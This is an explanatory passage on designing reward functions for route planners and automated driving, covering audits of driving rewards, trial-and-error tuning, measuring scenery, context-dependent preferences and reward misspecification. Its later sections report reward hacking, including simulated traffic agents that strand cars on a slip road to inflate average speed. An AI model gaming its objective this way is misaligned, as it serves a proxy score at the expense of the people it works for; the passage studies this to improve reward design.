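Researchers who design driving rewards have mostly not used measured exchange rates. The best evidence is an audit by Knox and colleagues, posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. It covers 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for automated driving, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They tried to reconstruct the full reward for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers. These rewards are for steering, speed or manoeuvres rather than route choice, but they are sums of weighted features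 like the one in the running example.

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | How a route reward could fail it | Failures in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A bonus for each turn towards the coast | 13 of 19 papers, arguably 15 |
| Order of preference | A higher return for a road the traveller likes less | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
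| Tolerance of risk | Using a motorway that jams more often than the traveller would accept | 9 of 9 testable rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Driving up and down the coast for ever | One mild case, none catastrophic |
| Missing features | No term for fuel | No count |
| Redundant features | Separate penalties for tolls and for total spending | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Raising *b* until the coast road wins | 8 of 8 disclosed processes |
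| Incomplete description | Publishing weights without the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

Shaping means adding rewards that guide behaviour instead of measuring results. The 13 papers rewarded cars for things such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each is usually a sign of good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight shaped rewards examined closely came with a separate statement of the true reward or any guarantee that the shaping was harmless.

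If the traveller cares about both minutes and tolls and the weights are right, any trade the agent makes between them to increase the reward also improves the trip. But if a term is only a proxy for what the traveller wants, the agent can increase that term while making the trip worse. For example, a traveller who wants to save money might ask to avoid tolls. The agent would then avoid a toll road even if its shorter distance saved more in fuel than the toll cost.

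For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. They could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and in seven the car that crashed scored higher. Those seven penalised collisions so lightly relative to progress that half a journey's progress outweighed a crash.

### Indifference points

The third check uses the probability at which a gamble and a sure thing are equally good. Take three outcomes, with A the worst and C the best, and write *G* for the return. The indifference point is the value of *p* that satisfies

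*G*(B) = *p* × *G*(C) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(A)

In the earlier example where the employer pays the toll, the motorway takes 26 minutes on a clear day and 66 on a jammed one, while the main road takes 42. If *p* is the probability that the motorway is clear, the two routes have the same expected reward when −42 = −26*p* − 66(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.6. An agent with this reward therefore takes the motorway whenever it is clear on more than 60 per cent of days. A traveller who would risk the motorway only if it were clear on at least 90 per cent of days needs a different reward.

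For automated driving, B is staying parked, C is a completed trip and A is a crash halfway. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy case where these have returns of 0, 10 and −50. The formula gives *p* = 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, so an agent would drive even if almost one trip in six ended in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert *p* into kilometres per collision by multiplying the trip length by (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) + 0.5), which counts the completed trips for each crash plus the half trip that ends in one. For a 10-kilometre trip, an agent with the toy reward would accept one collision every 55 kilometres. To require a million kilometres between collisions, the designer would have to change the −50 to about −1,000,000.

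Even under the strictest of the nine rewards in the audit, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. That driver's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, all nine rewards would still allow more frequent crashes. It is fairer to criticise the audit for including a racing video game among its nine tasks and for leaving out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

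Knox and colleagues accept that a large collision penalty can teach an inexperienced agent to stay parked, which could be an argument for a small one. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The true value should be based on how much risk people accept, regardless of the agent's current skill.

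### Putting everything in dollars

Knox and colleagues also propose measuring every feature in money, so a designer could add them up without weights. The reward for a trip would be the change in expected net profit across everyone it affects, with non-financial outcomes priced based on what people would pay for them.

At $20 an hour, a minute costs 33 cents. The motorway then costs $16, including $10 for time and $6 for the toll, and the main road costs $14. The coast road costs $15, which is $18.33 for time minus $3.33 for scenery at *b* = 0.5. These are the earlier totals of 48, 42 and 45 divided by three. The roads rank in the same order because the price of a minute is the same weight in another form.

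Designers who express rewards in money still need exchange rates, but they can use rates that others have already estimated. USDOT put the value of a statistical life, which prices small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, an extra one-in-a-million risk of death on a route costs $11.60, nearly twice the toll. The designers of the 19 driving rewards could have used such a figure to set their collision penalties.

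Other features are harder to value. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, time lost to the police and the courts, and possibly prison. Progress towards the destination is also a problem. If each kilometre has the same value, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather have the second. Nobody charges for scenery by the kilometre, so the designer has to ask travellers what they would give up for it.

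### What later reviewers found

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, revisited driving rewards, including some published in 2023. Most of the papers they reviewed added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules without explicit weights. The size of each term then acts as its weight, so the designer still chooses how much each one counts. Other papers used hand-tuned weights. A common safety term was a fixed penalty for any collision, which treats a low-speed bump and hitting a pedestrian at speed as equally bad.

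None of the papers used a reward that changed with the driving context, and they consistently left out costs such as fuel. The only method the reviewers found for validating a reward was the set of eight checks, which they considered hard to apply. For example, looking for loopholes by hand is impractical in something as complex as driving. Several papers appear in both reviews, so the second is only partly independent of the first. The second review still gives little sign that practice had improved by 2024.

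### What trial and error does to a reward

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had written a weighted sum, trained an agent and adjusted the weights or features until they liked the behaviour. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 per cent had also used trial and error for their most recent reward.

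They then watched 30 people design a reward. All had experience of reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

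In this simple world, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the task. Most of the failures appeared only in harder layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, but with them in opposite corners only 47 per cent did. A traveller who tunes *a* on the first trip alone runs the same risk. Both *a* = 3 and *a* = 11 lead to a route that avoids that toll, but only *a* = 11 rules out paying $6 to save an hour.

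The main cause was that most participants (83 per cent) rated how good each state was without working out what the ratings would add up to over time. Only 30 per cent remarked on how rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking looks sensible. A scenic bonus with *b* above 1 fails for the same reason.

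Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and many did not keep their best one. Booth and colleagues tested 22 people's rewards with three standard learning algorithms. For 15 of them (68 per cent), a reward they had tried and dropped clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. This is a generous definition of failure, because one algorithm out of three was enough. A separate computer experiment with 5,196 rewards supports the finding more strongly. The researchers ranked the rewards by how well agents learned from them. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

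Weights tuned until an agent behaves well may therefore reflect the algorithm as much as the preference. A route planner that calculates the best route exactly avoids this problem, but its weights can still suit only the trips its designer tried.

The experiment covered one grid world, where the researchers could measure success by counting the steps without hunger. A scenic drive has no such measure. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. That study had no true reward to compare these with, so the researchers counted unwanted events such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping.

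Language models can now do the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods in which a model writes a reward, a program trains an agent with it, and the model revises the reward after seeing the results. The tasks involve simulated robots, not routes. Most of the rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, with diminishing returns. Only four of 30 variations of the procedure clearly helped. Automation makes each trial less work for the designer, but someone still has to judge whether a high-scoring agent is doing what people want.

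### Choosing between rewards

Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners an easier task in the same grid world. The participants saw two finished reward functions at a time and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 example runs. When they had only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance.

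Their success rate rose to 93 per cent when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert, and to 95 per cent when they saw a chart as well. Without ties, the score is the share of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. Suppose the traveller prefers the main road, then the coast road, then the motorway. At *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.7, the reward wrongly ranks the coast road above the main road but agrees with the traveller on the other two pairs, so the score is 0.33. At *b* = 0.5, all three pairs agree and the score is 1.

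The study was small, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it was more consistent than a real person's would be. The comparison also left out the time needed to produce a ranking. Even so, people trained in the field found it hard to predict behaviour from a handful of weights, which is a reason to show travellers routes when asking about *a* and *b*.

### Can people without training write rewards?

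*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), a study in the journal of the Reinforcement Learning Conference, tested whether members of the public find goals easier to write than rewards. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a reward was a table of scores for taking certain actions when certain facts were true. The main study had 30 participants, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, and wrote a goal and a reward that would produce each behaviour. The other 15 read goals and rewards and picked the video that matched.

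The writers got 47 per cent of the rewards right but only 18 per cent of the goals. Many had listed facts that were true along the way but not at the end, such as the robot holding the suitcase. When the researchers changed the videos to show facts becoming false, five new participants got 73 per cent of the goals and 67 per cent of the rewards right. In a third version, with 15 participants and scores for facts alone, both figures were 67 per cent. The readers got 93 per cent of the goals and 91 per cent of the rewards right.

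People still strongly preferred goals. In the main study, 87 per cent of the writers found goals easier to specify than rewards. Writing a reward took about 80 per cent longer, and participants rated its workload at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for a goal.

These results look much better than those of the trained participants in the grid world, but the tasks were easier. Nothing happened at random and the agents could not get stuck in loops, so the mistake behind the endless drinking could not occur. Participants also copied a behaviour they had just seen and did not have to decide how much of one thing they would give up for another. On the three roads, every route meets the goal "be in the town". Adding "without having paid a toll" recreates the on/off switch, so a traveller who would pay $6 to save an hour, but not to save 12 minutes, still has to supply an exchange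 rate between money and time.

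## What makes a road scenic, and when does the driver care?

Even if a traveller could state *a* and *b* exactly, the reward function would still be incomplete, because it also needs a count of scenic kilometres. The running example assumed that the coast road has 20, and the choice of route is sensitive to that number. At *b* = 0.7 the coast road beats the main road by one minute (−41 against −42), and it needs at least 18.6 scenic kilometres to win. If the measure misses two of the twenty, the traveller takes the main road. The traveller also takes the main road if the measure is right about the coast but wrongly counts two kilometres of the main road as scenic, since that raises the main road's return to −40.6.

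Designers therefore need a stand-in for scenery. The easiest to obtain is land-use data, which already marks coast, forest and parkland. It misses attractive places that are not natural, such as the buildings in *The scenicness of historic buildings rivals that of natural features*, a study of English towns and cities. It also doesn't distinguish attractive green space from dull green space.

### Votes on London streets

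For *The Shortest Path to Happiness*, Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello (2014) used a website that showed visitors two street scenes and asked which was more beautiful, quieter or happier. Their route planner was for walkers in central London, but a planner for drivers would face the same problem of measuring these qualities. In four months 3,301 people took part, 29 per cent of them from outside the UK. They judged 258 pictures from Google Street View and 310 from Geograph, a volunteer archive of photographs of Britain and Ireland. Each picture's score depended on the share of votes it won.

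The researchers divided the area into 532 squares, 200 metres on a side, and converted the scores into values with a curve. They tried five curves and reported the cubic one because it gave the largest improvements. On a cubic curve, a place with half the top score counts for an eighth as much as one with the top score. If the whole coast road had half the top score, its 20 kilometres would count as 10 on a straight line and 2.5 on the cubic. At *b* = 0.7, the bonus would be 7 minutes on the straight line and 1.75 minutes on the cubic, with the same votes and weight.

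Their planner had no *b*. It went through the possible paths from shortest to longest, kept the one whose squares had the best average rank, and stopped when longer paths brought too little improvement. The stopping rule therefore determined how much extra walking a better view was worth, although no walker had said how much farther they would go for one.

Across 190 pairs of landmarks, the routes chosen for beauty scored 30 per cent higher on beauty than the shortest routes. This result is partly circular, because the same votes were used to choose the routes and to score them. The recommended routes were 12 per cent longer on average, or about seven and a half minutes, but about 40 per cent longer when the destination was one kilometre away.

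In a smaller independent check, thirty people rated unlabelled maps of routes from Euston Square to Tate Modern on a five-step scale with 2 as the neutral answer. The shortest route had median ratings of 1.5 to 2, and the route built from happiness votes did best overall, reaching 3. The participants did not object to the extra walking time, but they viewed the routes on a web page rather than walking them.

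The votes also show how imprecise the word "scenic" is. Beauty scores correlated fairly closely with happiness scores (0.64) but much less with quiet scores (0.33). A planner that maximises beauty may therefore disappoint a driver who asks for a "scenic" road mainly to get away from traffic.

### Counting photographs

Collecting votes takes a lot of people, so Quercia and colleagues also tried to predict beauty from 3.7 million pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Their formula was

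beauty = 0.37 + 0.03 × log(number of pictures) + 0.20 × (positive words) − 0.21 × (negative words)

where the last two terms measure the emotional words in the pictures' tags. It explained 31 per cent of the variation in the voted scores. The London participants were neutral about a route based on it. In Boston, where 54 people took part, a Flickr route had a median rating of 3 against 1 for the shortest.

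In that formula, more photographs mean slightly more beauty, but across Britain as a whole, places with more photographs tend to be rated less scenic. *Quantifying scenic areas using crowdsourced data* (Seresinhe, Moat and Preis, 2017) compared Flickr pictures from 2013 with ratings from Scenic-Or-Not, a website where visitors score photographs of Britain from 1 to 10. Areas dense in photographs, such as London and Manchester, had the lowest scenic ratings, while highly rated Scotland had few photographs. A designer who applied the central London weight on photographs to the whole country would steer drivers towards city centres.

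A photo count depends on how many people with cameras pass by as well as on what they see. *Using social media to quantify spatial and temporal dynamics* points out that densely populated areas have more Flickr users and that people may take fewer pictures close to home. A coast road used mainly by local people could have almost no pictures, while a main road past a famous cathedral has thousands. *Social media and deep learning capture the aesthetic quality of the landscape* reports that Flickr is most popular with men aged 40 to 60 and that a few very active accounts usually supply a large share of the photos.

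Filtering the pictures helps only to a limited extent. Seresinhe and colleagues removed photographs taken inside mapped buildings, yet an image classifier classified 23 per cent of a sample of the remaining photographs as indoor scenes. Their automatically generated list of words similar to "scenic" included "tourist" and "snowmobiling".

Photo data from Flickr, combined with map data, still improved estimates of scenic ratings beyond what population figures and urban or rural categories could give. *Crowdsourcing architectural beauty* found that photo frequency predicts how people rate buildings, but warned that some buildings become icons regardless of how they look. Photo counts are therefore more useful as one part of a scenic score than as the whole score.

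Ratings of a standard set of pictures avoid the crowding problem. Scenic-Or-Not uses photographs from Geograph, which asks its contributors to document each square kilometre rather than make it look attractive. But these photographs don't necessarily show what a driver sees, because the road may run between high hedges.

### Scores from vision models

A model that can interpret images could score every street picture along a road, and recent tests give a rough idea of how often it would agree with people. *UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Place Pulse 2.0, a collection of more than a million human choices between pairs of street images from 56 cities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the street that people found more beautiful in 62.9 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. When the human voters were split into two halves, the halves agreed with each other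 78 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the quality they judged.

The researchers then had the model score each street on separate visible qualities, such as greenery, colour and cleanliness, and weighted those qualities using human votes on similar pairs. Accuracy on beauty rose to 69.8 per cent, but with roughly a hundred test pairs and a margin of 5 to 10 points, the improvement could be luck. The greenery score alone picked the winner in 64.4 per cent of pairs, about as often as GPT-4o's overall judgement, so asking a large model to judge beauty may add little to asking it to score greenery.

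For a route planner, 63 per cent accuracy is better than it sounds if the errors are random. Suppose people prefer the coast to the main road in each of 21 side-by-side comparisons. A model that is right 62.9 per cent of the time, independently on each pair, has about an 89 per cent chance of rating the coast higher in most of them. Systematic errors don't cancel out, because a model that undervalues old stone villages will undervalue every one along the road.

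Newer models have been harder to compare directly with people. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 3,000 street scenes from around the world. Their beauty scores had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.64 with those of an older model trained on human votes, which is only indirect evidence that they agree with people. The study also tested whether the models reproduced differences between men and women, age groups and countries. The models gave the same answer for every group in 81.7 per cent of cases and matched the human pattern in only 2.2 per cent. A planner using such scores would apply the same idea of a beautiful road to everyone.

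*UrbanFeel (2025)* is more favourable, reporting that most models equalled or exceeded human accuracy on judgements such as "beautiful" and "safe". But the models averaged only 50.6 per cent on safety, their best category, so individual people were apparently not very accurate either. Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, compared seven models with 12 Montreal residents on 100 scenes, half of them synthetic. Most models did better on visible features than on impressions, and they tended to do better where the residents agreed with one another. Where people disagree about a view, there may be no single right score for it.

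Some projects train a model on another model's estimates instead of directly on people's ratings. *Cross-View Urban Sensing (2026)* takes its labels from a model trained on 331 people's ratings of Amsterdam streets, then trains a second model to predict those labels from map and satellite-based data. Any bias the first model picked up from the Amsterdam ratings carries over to the second. All these image tests used urban scenes, so the models' accuracy on a coast road is unknown.

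### The coast on Sunday, the motorway on Monday

Suppose the count of 20 scenic kilometres is right. A driver may still want the coast on one day and have no interest in it on another. One way to write this is to make the reward depend on context:

*R*(*s*, *a* | *c*) = −(minutes) − *a*(*c*) × (dollars of toll) + *b*(*c*) × (scenic kilometres)

On the left, *s* is the junction, *a* is the road the driver takes out of it, and *c* is the context (the circumstances of the trip). On the right, *a*(*c*) and *b*(*c*) are the earlier weights, which now depend on the context. If the software has access to *c*, it can include *c* in the state, so this is still an ordinary Markov reward.

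Suppose a driver goes out for pleasure on Sunday and pays her own toll, so *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.9. On Monday she is due at work and her employer refunds most of the toll, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1. The last column uses the average of the two sets of weights.

| Road | Sunday (*a* = 4, *b* = 0.9) | Monday (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.1) | Average (*a* = 2.5, *b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll motorway | −54 | −36 | −45 |
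| Main road | −42 | −42 | −42 |
| Coast road | −37 | −53 | −45 |

The driver wants the coast road on Sunday and the motorway on Monday, but software using the averaged reward picks the main road on both days. If it has to use one route for both days, the main road is the best choice, with a combined return of −84 against −90 for either alternative. With the day as an input, the software could choose the right road each time and raise the total to −73. The 11-minute difference comes from the missing context, so better average weights cannot recover it.

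Averaging the weights over all her trips makes the Sunday route worse. With five working days to one Sunday, the averages are *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.23, and the agent takes the motorway every time. By her Sunday weights, the motorway is 17 minutes worse than the coast road.

### How many weights?

How much a driver cares about scenery or tolls can depend on whether they are in a hurry, whether they have passengers, whether it is dark, and who pays. If each of these four conditions has only two possible values, there are 16 contexts. Using two weights in each context requires 32 weights instead of two, and adding rain as a fifth condition doubles that to 64. At five questions per weight, the designer would have to ask each driver 320 questions.

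The usual way to keep the number of parameters down is to assume that each condition changes a weight by a fixed amount. With four conditions, each of the two weights then needs a starting value and four adjustments, or ten numbers in total. But the assumption can fail. Suppose *b* starts at 0.5, a passenger who likes views adds 0.3 and darkness subtracts 0.5. At night with the passenger, *b* is 0.3, so the agent will drive further for a view that neither person can see. Having each condition multiply the weight instead fixes this case with the same ten numbers, since darkness can multiply *b* by zero. Multiplication also works for hurry. The weight on a minute is fixed at one, so if hurry makes each minute matter twice as much, both *a* and *b* halve.

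Darkness arguably belongs in the measurement of the road rather than in the driver's weights, because it removes the view for everybody. Participants in the London study made similar remarks about crowds. One called Fleet Street beautiful for its history but said it could be colourless and busy depending on the time of day. Another said the area around St Paul's would be nice at weekends, when the City is quiet. Separating the two saves work because a designer can use data from all drivers to learn how a road changes after dark, but must learn separately how much each driver minds being late.

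The software has the time and the weather forecast, but no information about who is paying or whether the driver is in a hurry. In the example, "Sunday" stood in for leisure, which would be wrong for a Sunday drive to hospital. The driver could supply this missing information in a request, and *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2025) suggests that language models could fit routes to wishes such as scenic views.

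### Evidence that one person's preferences vary

Differences between people are easy to find. *Explanatory variables underlying the route choice decisions of tourists*, a 2018 survey at Geiranger Fjord in Norway, collected 408 responses and observed 60 routes from 12 starting points.

It is harder to show that one person's preferences change from trip to trip. The US Department of Transportation assumes they do when it values business travel above personal travel. Quercia and colleagues came closer to observing such a change, because they had the same 30 people rate the same routes for three imagined trips. When participants imagined having spent the day in crowds and traffic, they gave the quiet route a median rating of 3 and the beautiful one a 1. But each trip came with a different question, about quiet, beauty or a friend's happiness, so the ratings could differ even if participants cared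 about each quality as much on one trip as on another.

In *Preference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Historical Route Estimation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues state that drivers' preferences are subjective and change with practical circumstances, but they do not measure the change. They cite earlier systems that produced better routes after their designers let preferences depend on context. This supports the claim only indirectly, because a context variable can also improve predictions by capturing traffic that the map leaves out. The reward Pan and colleagues propose compares a new route with past ones and averages the differences, so for the driver above, five motorway trips would outweigh one Sunday on the coast.

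None of these studies followed the same drivers over many trips and recorded why they travelled, which would have given stronger evidence. It is reasonable to believe that people care less about scenery when they are late, but the size of the effect, which is needed to set *b*(*c*), is much less certain.

### Are the weights there before anyone asks?

Giving the driver separate weights for Sunday and Monday still assumes that she has definite preferences on each day. Many psychologists doubt this and think people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. The classic evidence comes from experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a modest win and another with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

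A traveller could do the same with roads. She might choose a 42-minute main road over a 55-minute road with 20 kilometres of coast, which implies that *b* is below 0.65, but then say that the same stretch of coast would be worth 16 extra minutes, which implies 0.8. Her answers could differ because she is thinking about her arrival time when she chooses a road and about the view when she values the coast.

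The opposing view is that she has a stable preference and reports it with errors. The economist Charles Plott argued that people discover what they prefer through practice and feedback, so inconsistent early answers do not show that they lack stable preferences. Many statistical models of choice also assume a fixed reward plus noise. The Bradley–Terry model, which Pan and colleagues describe, gives the probability of choosing one route over another as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference in their rewards. At *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, the main road's reward is 3 minutes higher than the coast road's. If one unit of *d* is five minutes, then *d* = 0.6 and she takes the main road about 65 per cent of the time and the coast road otherwise, with no change in her weights or circumstances.

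A designer can partly test which account fits by asking the same travellers about the same trip several times in each format. Random errors should scatter around the same value of *b* in both formats. If the gap between 0.65 and 0.8 persists over many repetitions, noise alone does not explain it.

The two accounts call for different designs. If preferences are stable, more questions bring the estimate closer to the truth, and the designer can average the answers within each context. If travellers construct their preferences, the average of 0.6 and 0.8 depends as much on the mix of questions as on the traveller. Here it is 0.7, which happens to put her on the coast road. The designer would do better to ask her shortly before she leaves, showing real routes, times and tolls on the screen as she will see them when she chooses, and to let her change her mind. Even then the layout matters, because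 an app that highlights the fastest route may help create the preference for speed that it later records.

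## What does an agent do when its reward is wrong?

Because the weights are so hard to set, the numbers in a reward function will usually be somewhat wrong. Often the agent picks the same road anyway. When it does pick a bad road, the reward may not be the cause.

### A wrong reward or a poor search

Suppose the driver's true weights are *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, and the agent takes the toll motorway on the first trip. The reward may be right, and the agent may have failed to find the best route, perhaps because it tried the main road only once, during roadworks. Or the agent may have found the best route for a misspecified reward, one that ranks some behaviours differently from the person it is meant to serve.

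A designer can tell whether the reward or the training is at fault by using the written reward to score the road the driver wanted. If the code has *a* = 3, the main road scores −42 and the motorway −48, so an agent that took the motorway missed a better score, and more training should help. If someone typed *a* = 1, the motorway scores −36 and beats the main road, so more training would only make the agent take the wrong road more reliably.

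A bad reward and a bad search can also hide each other. An agent that searches badly may never find the behaviour that the bad reward favours, which leaves the driver better off.

### Fifteen instead of three

Suppose the designer writes *a* = 15 for this driver. On the first trip, the motorway's return drops from −48 to −120, but the main road still has the highest return, −42, as it does for every *a* above 2. A designer who checks this trip sees the agent choose the right road and has no reason to check others.

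On the second trip, the $6 toll saves 60 minutes, but the agent now counts the toll as 90 minutes instead of 18. It therefore takes the free road, and the driver loses the equivalent of 42 minutes even though the search worked correctly.

The error matters only when a toll road saves between 3 and 15 minutes per dollar, or between 18 and 90 minutes for a $6 toll. Below 18 minutes, both weights lead to the free road, and above 90 both lead to the toll road. In between, the driver loses the time the toll road would have saved, minus 18 minutes, so the loss can reach almost 72 minutes. In a city where no $6 toll saves more than 15 minutes, a designer could test a thousand trips without seeing a wrong route.

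### Bends and the carsick passenger

A feature that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero. Suppose the driver would drive half a minute longer to avoid each sharp bend because her passenger gets carsick. The coast road has 40 such bends and the main road has 4. At *b* = 0.7, the written reward puts the coast road ahead by one minute (−41 against −42). With the bends included, the coast road is worth −61 and the main road −44, so the agent chooses the road that is worse for her by the equivalent of 17 minutes of driving.

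Zero is an extreme weight. An agent with no term for bends would accept a thousand of them to save one second.

Leaving a feature out of the reward does less harm if it is correlated with one that the reward includes. Winding roads tend to be slow, so a penalty on travel time keeps the car off most of them, even without a separate penalty for winding roads. But some winding roads are fast, and an agent that searches for the highest reward will find them.

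Nine of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed used driving rewards with no term for passenger comfort. The reviewers considered this omission harmful to what the agent learns.

### When an omission becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, determined when leaving something out of an objective must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so the person can't have unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes and maximizes it as far as it can.

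Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest value. If a missing attribute were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest value might be quite tolerable, so a second theorem shows when the person ends up badly off. For any level of wellbeing, however low, the robot eventually leaves the person below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind if and only if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of achievable states at or above any given level of wellbeing is compact.) Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns are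 enough, meaning that each further unit of an attribute adds less and less wellbeing for the resources it uses.

The proof extends the same swap. Among the acceptable states, which keep the person at or above the chosen level, one scores highest on the robot's objective. From that state, the robot can still raise its score by giving up some of an attribute the objective omits for more of one it includes. The highest possible score therefore lies outside the acceptable states, and a robot that keeps optimising must leave them.

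The effect is easy to reproduce in an invented road example. A planner that scores routes only by travel time searches increasingly detailed maps, and each extra bend again adds half a minute to the drive.

| Map | Minutes saved | Extra bends | Gain to the driver, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main roads | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Main and minor roads | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Every lane | 9 | 40 | −11 |

The planner's own score improves each time it gets a better map, but the driver would have done best with the first one.

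The theorem's unlimited loss does not apply to a real map, because a trip can contain only a limited number of bends. The model also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, but some roads are both quick and straight. The agent can trade straightness for speed only where the map offers a faster road with more bends.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold everything outside the objective at its current level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. For example, a planner could look for faster routes only among those with no more bends than the driver's usual route. But someone must first think to include bends, and it is hard to hold a large, unknown set of attributes constant.

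The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective. This guarantees an improvement if the robot changes the world slowly between revisions, does not waste resources, and works on whatever the person currently cares about most. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe instruction in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies, so that the person revises the objective while the robot holds everything else fixed, leads to the best achievable state.

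### Cars that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents do more harm with a wrong reward. (This is a different team from the Pan and colleagues who studied drivers' past routes.) They wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on each wrong reward and scored their behaviour with the true one.

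In the traffic setting, the agent controls the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. It observes the position and speed of those automated cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. In one version, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and in another, four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The true reward favours short commutes and low acceleration, a proxy for low carbon emissions.

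The researchers varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the setting. The traffic results were:

| Written reward | Kind of error | Lower true reward? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
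| Speed measured only near the merge | Too small an area | Yes | Yes |

An agent rewarded for average speed instead of commute time can make commutes longer, even though faster traffic normally shortens them. With this reward, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the cars on the motorway slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the slip road and left them there. Motorway traffic no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the stranded cars made the average commute much longer.

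An agent rewarded for average speed can earn more reward by stopping a car than by letting it merge. As an invented example, suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, it drives at 80 km/h and the other 19 drive at 90, for an average of 89.5. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 100 and the average is 95, even though the stopped car counts as zero.

At a certain network size, the written reward jumped and the true reward dropped, and the results for smaller networks gave little warning of this. The true reward also fell when the researchers let traffic agents control acceleration more finely, while the written reward stayed about the same. In the Atari game, when the penalty for jerky movement was too small, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

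Across all four settings, five of the nine wrong rewards led to worse behaviour, four of them suddenly. The researchers chose the errors themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real designers' errors would lead to worse behaviour. The error in the merging example is also easier to detect than it looks, because average speed at the merge had a negative correlation with the true reward. Most of the written rewards had a strong positive correlation with it, which would reassure a designer who checked.

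### When is a wrong reward safe?

The usual name for behaviour like this is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward and badly on what its author wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which wrong rewards rule it out completely. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

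*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

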